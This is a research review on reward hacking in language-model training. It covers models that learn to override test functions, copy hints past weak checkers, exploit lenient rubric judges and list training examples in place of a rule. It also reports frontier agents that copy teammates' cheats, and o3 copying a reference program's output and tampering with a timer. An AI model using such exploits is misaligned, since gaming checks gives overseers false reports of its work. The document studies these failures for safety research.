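The clearest contrast to EleutherAI's slow runs comes from an environment built on LeetCode, a collection of programming puzzles. The prompt names run_tests() as the function that will evaluate the model's solution, but doesn't include its code. If the model defines its own run_tests() in its answer, that function replaces the real tests.

Before training, Qwen3-4B replaced or tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of its answers. With GRPO and 256 answers per step, it learned to exploit this loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it passed about 79% of held-out problems solely by replacing the tests. The prompt never told the model that it could replace the tests, and the developers planted no examples in its fine-tuning data.

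The exposure here was at most 0.23 rewarded exploits per step. The table compares this and other cases with the equation that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their own runs.

| Experiment | Rewarded exploits per step at the start | Onset from the fitted equation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, nothing planted | under 0.03 | after step 10,000 | No onset in 300 steps |
| Prime Intellect, the word "Tuesday" | 0.2 | step 1,500 | In 48% of texts at step 100 |
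| LeetCode loophole, Qwen3-4B | at most 0.23 | step 1,300 or later | Learned by steps 80 to 100 |
| Prime Intellect, the word "copper" | 0.4 | step 720 | In half of texts at step 45 |
| Lyu and colleagues, "{" planted | 4.3 to 4.6 | step 60 | Onset at step 40 |

The equation is off by more than a factor of ten for the middle three cases, although for Prime Intellect the table uses a later stage than the 5-point rise that the equation predicts. So the number of rewards needed for onset varies with how strongly each reward changes the model. The learning rate was 100 times higher in Prime Intellect's runs than in Lyu and colleagues' runs, and 70 times higher in the LeetCode runs. These ratios exaggerate the difference, because the LeetCode runs trained only a small set of added weights, for which higher rates are normal.

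Prime Intellect's results also suggest that learning time rises more slowly than one over a word's starting frequency. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of texts before training and reached half of them in 11 steps. "Copper" was 25 times rarer but took only four times as long. This looks more like a word's frequency growing by a constant percentage each step. But Prime Intellect reports only one run per word, and the starting frequencies of "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" match counts of 1, 2 and 3 in 640 texts, so the true frequencies could easily be several times higher or lower.

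*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used a real code checker to test how the hacking rate before training affects onset, defined as the first step at which at least half of the outputs were hacks. Its 325 GRPO runs trained models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems with one of two loopholes, either the replaceable test function or a check that ran only the examples printed in the prompt. A higher starting rate did not reliably bring an earlier onset, and one starting model took considerably longer to reach onset than another with a lower rate.

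Other settings changed onset even when the starting model was the same:

- **More answers per problem brought onset forward.** Exposure predicts this, because going from 16 to 64 answers per problem quadruples the number of outputs per step.
- **The learning rate made a large difference.** At less than half the usual rate, the typical run seems never to have reached onset. This would change the number of rewards needed, not the exposure.
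- **The order of the problems mattered too.** Four orders that the team had designed to delay hacking had onsets 97% later on average than four ordinary ones. Putting easy problems first tended to bring onset forward, perhaps because the hard problems then came together at the end, where few correct answers competed with the exploit.

Onset also varies by chance between runs with identical settings. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five such runs to predict the median of five more, they were off by 24% on average.

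These findings are consistent with those of Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns within a single run. Those patterns share the same learning rate, problems and competing correct answers, so they differ mostly in exposure, whereas between runs the other factors vary too. Deng and colleagues also counted failed attempts as hacks, so their starting rate doesn't measure exposure exactly. The flaw itself can matter in ways other than exposure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted six different biases in judges that grade against a list of criteria. Onset times varied substantially, which the paper links to how closely each bias was entangled with the task.

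Exposure explains why planted examples and prompts that ask for exploits speed up learning, and why a rare exploit can go unseen for hundreds of steps. The evidence that it predicts which exploit comes first is limited to one 1.5-billion-parameter model, 14 known patterns and judges that grade mathematics. The LeetCode runs offered the model one planted loophole at a time, so they couldn't test whether exposure predicts which of several flaws in a real code checker the model will exploit first. Neither the ranking nor the timing rule has been tested on models far larger than those in these experiments.

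## How exploitation grows as training continues

Once a model regularly earns rewards for an exploit, training makes both the exploit and correct answers more common. The exploit's share of accepted outputs grows only if exploits increase proportionally faster than correct answers.

### Equal rewards leave the ratio unchanged

Take one prompt, a pass-or-fail checker and an idealized update that reweights every output according to its reward r:

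new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here β sets the strength of the update. Aouad and colleagues use this formula as an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting distribution. Let g be the probability of a correct answer and h the probability of an exploit. If both always pass, both have r = 1, so the update multiplies them by the same factor:

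h′/g′ = (h × e^β) / (g × e^β) = h/g

Suppose that 30% of outputs are correct, 0.3% are exploits and the checker rejects the rest. Once training has eliminated the rejected outputs, about 99% are correct and 1% are exploits. Exploits per attempt have more than tripled, but they have made up about 1% of accepted outputs throughout.

Real training doesn't follow this update exactly. A model that always passes earns full reward whatever its mix of correct answers and exploits, so the reward alone gives it no reason to preserve the original ratio. *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, by Moya and colleagues, gives a simple example with one correct answer, one exploit and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable weight. Under ordinary gradient ascent, the ratio changes at the rate

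d/dt ln(h/g) = (1 − p)(h − g)

where p = g + h is the share of outputs that pass. The more common of the two gains on the other, because the model samples it more often and so reinforces it more. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the same winner-take-all pattern in a mathematical model of GRPO. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure towards a single outcome comes from the objective of maximising expected reward, and a KL penalty only opposes it.

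With either kind of update, an exploit that starts out much rarer than correct answers on a prompt won't overtake them on that prompt. A rise in the share of responses that exploit the checker must therefore have some further cause.

### Exploits that pass more reliably

Checkers sometimes reject correct answers, for example because a test times out. If correct answers pass with probability t and an exploit passes with probability f, each idealized update multiplies the ratio of exploits to correct answers by about e^(β(f − t)). With t = 0.8, f = 1 and β = 0.1, the ratio grows by 2% per update. If the model starts with one exploit for every 100 correct answers, it produces one for every 10 after about 115 updates and equal numbers of each after about 230.

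Random errors in the checker are much less dangerous. Rad and colleagues modeled a checker that gives every wrong answer the same chance of passing. In this model, the direction of learning depends only on J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones. If J is positive, wrong answers die out and noise mainly slows learning, but if J is negative, wrong answers take over. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards, accuracy rose for positive J and fell for negative J.

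A checker can have a good average J and still be exploitable. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers, 5% of ordinary mistakes and every instance of one exploit. J is 0.85 for the ordinary mistakes and −0.1 for the exploit, so training would remove the mistakes while the exploit slowly displaced the correct answers.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a model that can't represent the ideal reweighted distribution will collapse onto a narrow set of passing outputs if the KL penalty is weak. This happens because even a small gain in acceptance eventually outweighs the penalty for moving away from the original mix of outputs.

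### Prompts that only an exploit can pass

As with repeated sampling, hard tasks can raise the hacked share across a training set while the ratio on every prompt stays constant. Suppose that on half the prompts, 30% of outputs are correct and 1% are exploits. On the other half, no outputs are correct, but the same exploit still makes up 1%. The table applies the idealized update with β = 0.1 to each prompt separately.

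| Updates | Accepted | Correct | Exploits | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 15% | 1% | 6% |
| 20 | 42% | 37% | 5% | 11% |
| 50 | 79% | 48% | 32% | 40% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 48% | 51% | 52% |

For the first 20 updates, most of the gain in acceptance rate is real. After 50 updates, nearly all further gain comes from exploits on the unsolvable prompts. The acceptance rate rises smoothly throughout, so a developer who watched only that rate would not notice the change.

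The difficulty of the training problems affects exploitation. Lyu and colleagues saw their judges exploited on hard problems but not on easy ones. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes coding runs in which easier problems slowed reward hacking and lowered its final level. To check that hacking wasn't just delayed in the easy runs, the researchers extended them from 400 to 800 steps, and the hacking rates barely changed. Having fewer problems that only an exploit can pass would explain this, although easy problems also give correct answers more chances to earn rewards early on.

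### Exploits that carry over between prompts

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a reward on one prompt also changes its answers to others. The correct solution to one programming puzzle may help little with the next, but replacing the test function works on all of them. Training can therefore reinforce this exploit across the whole training set.

Moya and colleagues derived a general condition for when this kind of sharing raises the hacked share. They assumed a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer, and exact gradient ascent in very small steps. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in the space of weights that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct answers, exploits and rejected answers. With q as the hacked share, the ratio of exploits to correct answers changes at the rate

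d/dt ln(h/g) = p(1 − p) [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|²]

The term with q, called hack bias, is never negative. It grows with the hacked share if the directions stay the same, so exploitation can reinforce itself. The other term, called correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors exploits over correct answers. It can also be negative and hold exploitation back. If s_G and s_H are identical, both terms are zero and the ratio stays constant, as it does under the idealized update.

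The researchers' own identities allow a shorter form of the same equation:

d/dt ln(h/g) = (1 − p)(s_G − s_H)·s_N

Training moves the model away from rejected answers. The accepted answers include both correct solutions and exploits, and whichever kind is more similar to the rejected answers becomes less common relative to the other. Failed honest attempts often resemble correct solutions, while a program that replaces its tests resembles neither. Penalizing honest failures could therefore suppress correct solutions more than exploits.

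In a small simulated task, Moya and colleagues changed the outcome of training by varying only the starting mix of answers. The checker accepted two thirds of answers at the start in each case, but the hacked share differed. At 10%, correctness rose throughout training. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. Acceptance increased in all three cases. Changing only the rejected answers could also prevent the decline in the 30% case.

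### A checker that reads only two digits

Moya and colleagues then tested a language model on a task with a known correct answer. Each prompt contains six digits and a table that maps each digit to a pair of digits, so the answer has 12 digits. The checker compares only the last two. The prompt also contains a 12-digit hint in which the last two digits are correct but the other ten include at least one error, so a model that copies the hint passes without doing the task.

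The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on mixtures of correct answers, copied hints and answers the checker would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses per round. The table gives averages over five runs for each mixture, measured on unseen combinations of digits and replacement tables.

| Fine-tuning mixture (correct / copied / rejected) | Stage | Accepted | Correct | Hacked share |
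|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 / 40 | Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 56.2% |
| 30 / 30 / 40 | After 20 rounds | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | Before GRPO | 80.5% | 31.2% | 61.2% |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | After 20 rounds | 98.8% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

After only 320 training responses, the model had almost stopped giving correct answers, even though the checker rewarded them as much as copied hints. Equal rewards therefore don't guarantee that the ratio of correct answers to copied hints stays constant in a real model.

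The set-up favored the exploit in several ways. Copied hints already made up more than half of the accepted answers, and copying is the same simple operation on every prompt. The rejected examples in the fine-tuning data were correct answers with the last digit changed, so training against them may have made correct answers less likely too. The experiment therefore shows how fast an established exploit can spread, but not how often a rare one would.

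A developer would have needed information about correctness from outside the training records to detect the decline. Moya and colleagues proved that the prompts, responses, rewards and updates look exactly the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. In their experiment, they checked a random sample of accepted answers and used the results to steer each update away from exploits. Checking a quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 per run, was enough to reach 95.2% correctness with the 30/30/40 mixture.

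### Weak and strong judges with a rubric

Open questions in medicine or science often have no single correct answer to check against, so a judge model grades each answer against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge credits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Scale AI, May 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models served as a reference panel and played no part in training. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited 10% of all criteria in medicine and 20% in science, compared with about 5% for the strong judge in both fields.

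Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the judge credited but had not credited at the previous measurement. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

| Judge and field | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
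| Strong, science | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the rise eventually levelled off. In medicine, models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, though the larger models earned higher scores from the panel.

This measure can rise even if the number of new wrong credits stays the same. If a model gains 39 wrong credits and 61 right ones, the wrong share is 39%. If it later gains another 39 wrong credits but only 21 right ones, because it already meets most of the criteria it can, the wrong share of those later gains is 65%. But the researchers describe training as producing more of the same kinds of error, so a shortage of new right credits probably isn't the whole explanation.

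Results on an outside benchmark also suggest that quality suffered. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score kept rising to 0.319 at step 350 and then stayed about level. Each configuration had only one training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

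*Only some of the errors a judge makes when grading against a rubric are implementation flaws.* If a criterion requires two things and the judge gives credit for an answer that meets only one, the answer is a checker exploit, because a judge that worked properly would have refused credit. Such half-met criteria made up 36% of the 53,447 wrong credits the researchers classified. In other cases, the judge treated something implied as stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. How strictly to read a criterion is often a matter of opinion, and the panel is itself made up of language models.

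The rubrics also put about 90% of their weight on rewarding answers for including something and very little on penalising errors or padding, a problem that no judge could fix. In medicine, panel models using the rubric preferred the final answers of the model trained with the strong judge to the original model's on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much wordier. This is reward hacking through a badly chosen metric, so the strong judge's steady error rate doesn't show that answer quality held steady.

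### The older law for learned reward models

The best-known formulas for how optimization damages quality come from Gao and colleagues in 2022. They measured how far optimization had moved the model by the square root of the KL divergence:

d = √KL

With R as the gain in true quality, which they measured with a larger reward model, they found

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

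The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is unrelated to the update strength above. Quality under best-of-N peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gently.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data. After seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, they tested the best-of-N formula with 60,000, and it still fitted. This was a modest extrapolation, though, because d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2. Larger reward models had smaller β, so quality declined more slowly. The size of the model being optimized mattered little. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, much as the three model sizes in the rubric study showed similar growth in wrong credits.

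A discrete bug can break the scaling law. A learned reward model is slightly wrong about almost every output, so error grows gradually as the search gets stronger. But if one output in 100,000 is an exploit that outscores every honest answer, best-of-N returns it 1% of the time with 1,000 samples, 45% with 60,000 and almost always with a million. Over that range, d increases only from 2.4 to 3.6. A smooth curve fitted to the first 1,000 samples would barely reflect the collapse that follows. Gao and colleagues gave a similar warning. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and expected that stronger ones might cause sudden changes that break the trend.

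A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early and didn't measurably improve true quality at a given KL. Moya and colleagues showed that limiting KL limits the change in the exploit rate to at most √(KL/2), so with a KL of 0.02 the rate can change by at most 10 percentage points. But this limit applies equally to increases and decreases in the exploit rate.

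Later work has extended the law without testing it on discrete bugs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data don't single out the logarithm. Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

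√min(ln M, KL)

where M is the number of human comparisons. Once KL exceeds about ln M, further optimization brings little benefit and risks harm. Supporting twice as much KL would therefore take roughly the square of the number of comparisons. In their experiments, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons produced the predicted slow growth, although a plain logarithm often fitted nearly as well. More preference data can reduce a reward model's general errors, but it won't fix a bug in a test harness.

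### Gradual growth, jumps and plateaus

Exploitation grew gradually in the rubric study, where each wrong credit added only a small part of the reward. It also grew slowly in EleutherAI's programming runs. The learned reward models of Gao and colleagues had smooth curves.

Exploitation rose most sharply when an exploit passed the whole check at once, such as by replacing the tests in the LeetCode runs or rewriting them in *Countdown-Code*. Moya and colleagues' exploit became dominant within 20 rounds, though its rate was already high at the start.

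A rise like this can happen without any sudden change inside the model. In the example where the ratio of exploits to correct answers grows by 2% per update, the hacked share takes 115 updates to go from 1% to 9%, then reaches 91% after another 230. A developer who measured it every 300 updates would see a jump, even though the growth rate stayed constant. The "phase transition" in *Rate or Fate?* is a change in the final outcome as J crosses zero, not a sudden event during training, and in that model learning is slowest close to the boundary. Deng and colleagues could simulate how changes in model size, learning rate or prompt order shift the onset of hacking, but they recommend their simulator for comparing training set-ups, not for reproducing a run in detail.

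Exploitation plateaued in the weak-judge runs and in the coding runs that continued to 800 steps. Under a pass-or-fail checker, growth should slow once nearly every output passes, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group whose rewards are all equal. The factor 1 − p in Moya and colleagues' equation has the same effect. Such a plateau may last only as long as the training problems stay the same. With harder problems, the checker would reject more outputs again, which would restore the pressure that favored the exploit.

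## Longer reasoning and agents that share findings

Once a model's weights are fixed, a developer can still increase optimization pressure by letting the model reason for longer or by running many copies that read each other's work. In both cases, later attempts can build on earlier ones, so the attempts are no longer independent.

### A rule that only lists the examples

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* measured how often models took shortcuts at different reasoning budgets. Each of its 1,000 logic puzzles describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The ordinary check tests whether the rule gives the correct labels for the trains in the puzzle. A model can pass by listing the eastbound trains instead of finding a rule. Some outputs disguised the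 list as a rule by naming individual cars.

To detect these lists, the researchers ran the same output through a second check, with every train and car renamed but their colours and other properties unchanged. A general rule still produces the right labels after the renaming, but a list fails because it uses the old names. The researchers counted an output as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second. Such a shortcut is a checker exploit if the first check was meant to enforce the instruction to find a general rule.

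The researchers ran GPT-5 mini at three levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens per puzzle | Puzzles solved | Shortcuts | Hacked share on the hardest 250 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,200 | 55% | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 4,900 | 68% | 32 | 24% |
| High | 13,100 | 80% | 83 | 35% |

Longer reasoning produced more correct rules and more shortcuts, but the number of shortcuts grew proportionally faster. On the hardest 250 puzzles, going from medium to high effort added about 50 correct rules and 41 shortcuts.

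Difficulty had a similar effect. Across all models, about 92% of the shortcuts were on the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-5 nano produced 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts, but 128 of the 132 from other models were also on the harder half.

The paper links shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It lists eight models as trained without this method, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, and none of them took shortcuts. GPT-4.5 solved only 2% of the hardest puzzles but never took the shortcut of listing the trains, so failing to find a rule isn't enough to produce a shortcut. However, two OLMo-3 models trained with verifiable rewards also took no shortcuts, and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. OLMo-3.1, which had more reinforcement learning than OLMo-3, took 13 shortcuts.

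A training experiment gives more direct evidence. Researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary check as its reward and the other with a second check. For the copy trained on the ordinary check, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. Its score on the ordinary check then kept rising while its score on the second check levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the copy trained on the second check, the gap stayed near zero throughout. This fits the exposure account, since the second check never rewards a list.

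### Why more reasoning can raise or lower exploitation

Suppose a model reasons until it finds either an honest solution or an exploit, and submits whichever comes first. As with repeated sampling against a pass-or-fail checker, longer reasoning adds exploits mainly on tasks that the model can't solve. If it finds an honest solution once per 10,000 tokens on average and an exploit once per 200,000, the chance that it submits an exploit stays below 5% however long it reasons. If it can't find an honest solution, the chance is 5% after 10,000 tokens, 39% after 100,000 and over 99% after a million.

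In practice, these rates change during an attempt. A model that reads the checker's code may find an exploit it would rarely have guessed, and repeated failure may make it more likely to cheat. Longer reasoning can also reduce exploitation, if the model reconsiders a shortcut or finds an honest solution instead.

Longer reasoning seems to have a small and inconsistent net effect on specification gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested six models at low and high reasoning effort in eight settings, where they could, for example, log an invalid sale or write code to satisfy an incorrect test. All six gamed more often overall at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed most,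 or tied for most, with no reasoning, so the direction of the effect can depend on whether the comparison starts from no reasoning or low effort. Most of the settings involve reward hacking in the wider sense, so the results may not apply to bugs in a checker.

*More reasoning effort can also mean more attempts at the checker.* In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), where agents redesign learning algorithms, raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased the median number of evaluations in a four-hour run from 4 to 16. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied such retries on coding tasks with contradictory tests, which no program can pass without cheating. Letting models resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Giving GPT-5 a way to stop and report the problem cut its rate from 54% to 9%, which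 suggests that much of its cheating came from having to keep trying. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

An automated search can produce an honest attempt and then go on to select an exploit. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents visible tests of individual features and hid other tests that combined them. More search steps did not close the gap between the visible and hidden test scores, and in the worst tenth of runs the gap often widened. In one run, the agent first wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search then selected a program that looked up stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare, and most of the gap came from programs whose features worked separately but not together.

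Within a long attempt, a model can also remember what worked. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of the earlier games, on a system where a file contained the answer. The models that read the file often played several games first, but once they had read it, they almost always read it again. A model that remembers the file's location doesn't have to search for it again, though some runs may also have been more prone to hacking from the start. Reading the file is also a case of using a leaked answer rather than exploiting a checker.

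### What token budgets are known to improve

Much better data exist on how longer attempts affect task success. *More compute, more capability*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes tests of frontier models with very large token budgets. About 8% of its short cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, but on a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

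AISI found that success on cybersecurity tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. A curve like this can arise when tasks differ widely in how much work they need, as with flaws in fuzzing.

These curves measure task success, not exploits. Exploits may not grow with the logarithm of the budget as task success does, since that would depend on how hard they are to find and which tasks remain unsolved.

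Allowing repeated submissions in an evaluation can give a flawed checker more chances to fail. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind part of AISI's summary, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, resubmission added 25 percentage points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9 points when they were not. When models received this feedback, 90% of the gain came within 13 submissions.

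A judge model graded these answers. If a judge accepted 1 in 100 wrong answers at random, a model that submitted 13 wrong answers would have a 12% chance of having at least one accepted. A judge's real errors are not independent, so the real chance could be higher or lower. Part of a measured gain from longer attempts could therefore come from false acceptances.

### One discovery for the whole team

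Now suppose that K agents each make t attempts and that each attempt has a chance p of finding an exploit. By the at-least-one formula, the chance that somebody finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

This is the same whether or not the agents communicate. The difference comes afterwards. An isolated agent can use the exploit only if it makes the discovery itself, so the expected number of agents using it is

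K[1 − (1 − p)^t] ≈ Kpt

If the agents communicate, one discovery is enough for all of them. Let a be the share of agents that use an exploit once they hear of it. If news travels instantly, the expected number of users is

aK[1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)] ≈ aK²pt

Both approximations hold while Kpt is small. In that range, communication multiplies the expected number of users by aK. Doubling the number of agents doubles the expected number of users if the agents are isolated and quadruples it if they communicate.

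The table uses 100 agents, p = 1 in 100,000 and a = 90%.

| Attempts per agent | Chance that anyone finds the exploit | Average users, isolated agents | Average users, communicating agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 57 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5 | 90 |

The averages for communicating agents hide an all-or-nothing outcome. With 100 attempts per agent, about nine teams in ten never use the exploit, and in the tenth nearly every agent does. In that team, exploits per attempt jump from 1 in 100,000 to about 90% with no change in the model or the checker. A pilot run with isolated agents could measure p accurately and still fail to predict this jump, because it does not measure a.

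Agents that share partial findings can also discover the first exploit sooner. Suppose an exploit requires two facts about the checker, and an attempt reveals each of them with a chance of 1 in 1,000. If 100 isolated agents make ten attempts each, the chance that any of them learns both facts is about 1%. If they pool their findings, the chance that the group learns both is 40%. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation shared their findings and, according to METR (2026), got further in trying to fool their scorer than they could have alone.

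### How readily agents copy a cheat

The share a varies widely with the model and with what agents see. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured copying in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for every round it played. The programming problems came from *ImpossibleBench*, and each had one test with a wrong expected answer. Agents could submit a correct program that failed this test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade. In the team experiments, a shared file showed the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round, usually labeled with whether the system had accepted it.

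Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. That contrast may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because if one agent cheats on a problem, its teammates may be more likely to cheat on it anyway. Vaid also ran a more controlled comparison by planting cheats in the file. Planting one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 cases.

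With no cheat in view, 44% of single agents (30 of 68) still cheated because one sentence in the instructions told them that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. Finding this exploit takes little skill, so the experiments mainly measure willingness to use it. If an exploit were hard to discover, agents would probably use it much less often before any sharing, and sharing would then show them how to cheat as well as make cheating seem permitted.

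Some agents copied cheats that a reviewing model had caught. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. The effect of seeing a cheat also carried over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem whose file was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

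Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

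The planted cheater can't have caused all of this directly. It had only six neighbors, about 3% of the 191 agents that were not planted, so most of the first 11% must have started cheating for other reasons. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem, and none of the 3,055 submissions on a second problem was a cheat. So few problems are not enough to tell how far a cheat would typically spread through a network.

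### When honest solutions crowd out an exploit

Agents can share correct solutions too, but in Vaid's experiments no honest program could pass. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that both honest solutions and exploits could pass. The researchers used reinforcement learning to produce agents that tricked the test software, then showed those agents' accepted programs to other models. A stricter checker identified which of the programs those models wrote were exploits.

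They also derived a condition for an exploit to spread along a chain of agents. Each agent sees k accepted programs from the one before it. If a small share x of accepted programs are exploits, the chance that the agent sees one is about kx. Let θ be the chance that it then submits an exploit of its own, and u the chance that it solves the task honestly when it sees none. For every u honest programs that pass, there are about kxθ exploits, so the share at the next step is roughly

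x′ ≈ (kθ/u) × x

The exploit spreads if kθ/u is above one and dies out if it is below one. With k = 5 and θ = 10%, kθ/u is 0.6 on tasks the agents solve 80% of the time and 2.5 on tasks they solve 20% of the time. With the same willingness to copy, the exploit can therefore die out on easy tasks but spread on hard ones.

The experiments broadly agree. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the exploits. On tasks that a model solved honestly at most half the time, several chains kept producing exploits after the original source had left. In one set of chains, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced more exploits over time, and the comments justifying them became more common and more persuasive. The equation treats θ as constant, so it would not capture this growth.

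Models differed greatly in how readily they copied exploits. After seeing ten accepted programs from one of the trained agents, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted an exploit 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 less than 1% of the time. But when GPT-5.5's first program failed and it could revise after seeing the error messages, it submitted an exploit on 25% of those tasks. These tasks were harder than average, so the two GPT-5.5 figures aren't directly comparable, but a test limited to first submissions would have missed nearly all of its exploits.

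Honest solutions also helped keep exploits out when one agent combined the work of several others into a final program. The final program sometimes kept the trained agent's exploit when only that agent's program had passed, but it almost never contained an exploit when an honest agent's program had passed too.

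## Cheating rates from one model generation to the next

When a developer replaces a model with a stronger one, every probability in the calculation can change at once. So far, two numbers have been enough to describe the rate of successful exploits: propensity and the false-positive rate. To compare models, it helps to divide propensity further, because a model can leave an exploit alone for two reasons. Either it didn't find the flaw, or it found the flaw and chose not to use it. The rate of successful exploits per attempt is then

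rate = F × C × W

where F is the chance that the model finds a usable flaw, C is the chance that it chooses to use a flaw it has found, and W is the chance that the exploit works.

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes an attempt by OpenAI's o3, recorded by METR in 2025, that shows all three steps. o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor and could read the scoring function. It noticed that its program could copy the reference program's output instead of computing its own (F). It went ahead, although it called this a "cheating route" in a code comment (C). The first version failed because of a type error, but the next one worked (W). o3 later also tampered with the timer so that it could record any running time it chose.

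The factors can move in opposite directions. The table compares two imaginary models.

| Model | Finds a flaw | Uses it | Exploit works | Attempts to cheat | Successful exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 50% | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Newer | 40% | 10% | 80% | 4% | 3.2% |

An evaluator who counted attempts would report that cheating had fallen by a fifth. One who counted successes would report a rise of 60%.

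Few published figures separate the factors, but EleutherAI's programming tests allow a rough estimate. When asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. If the request made them fully willing and didn't help them find the flaws, then F × W was about 35% for both. Dividing their lower rates without the request by 35% gives a willingness, C, of about 70% for GPT-OSS and below 15% for Qwen.

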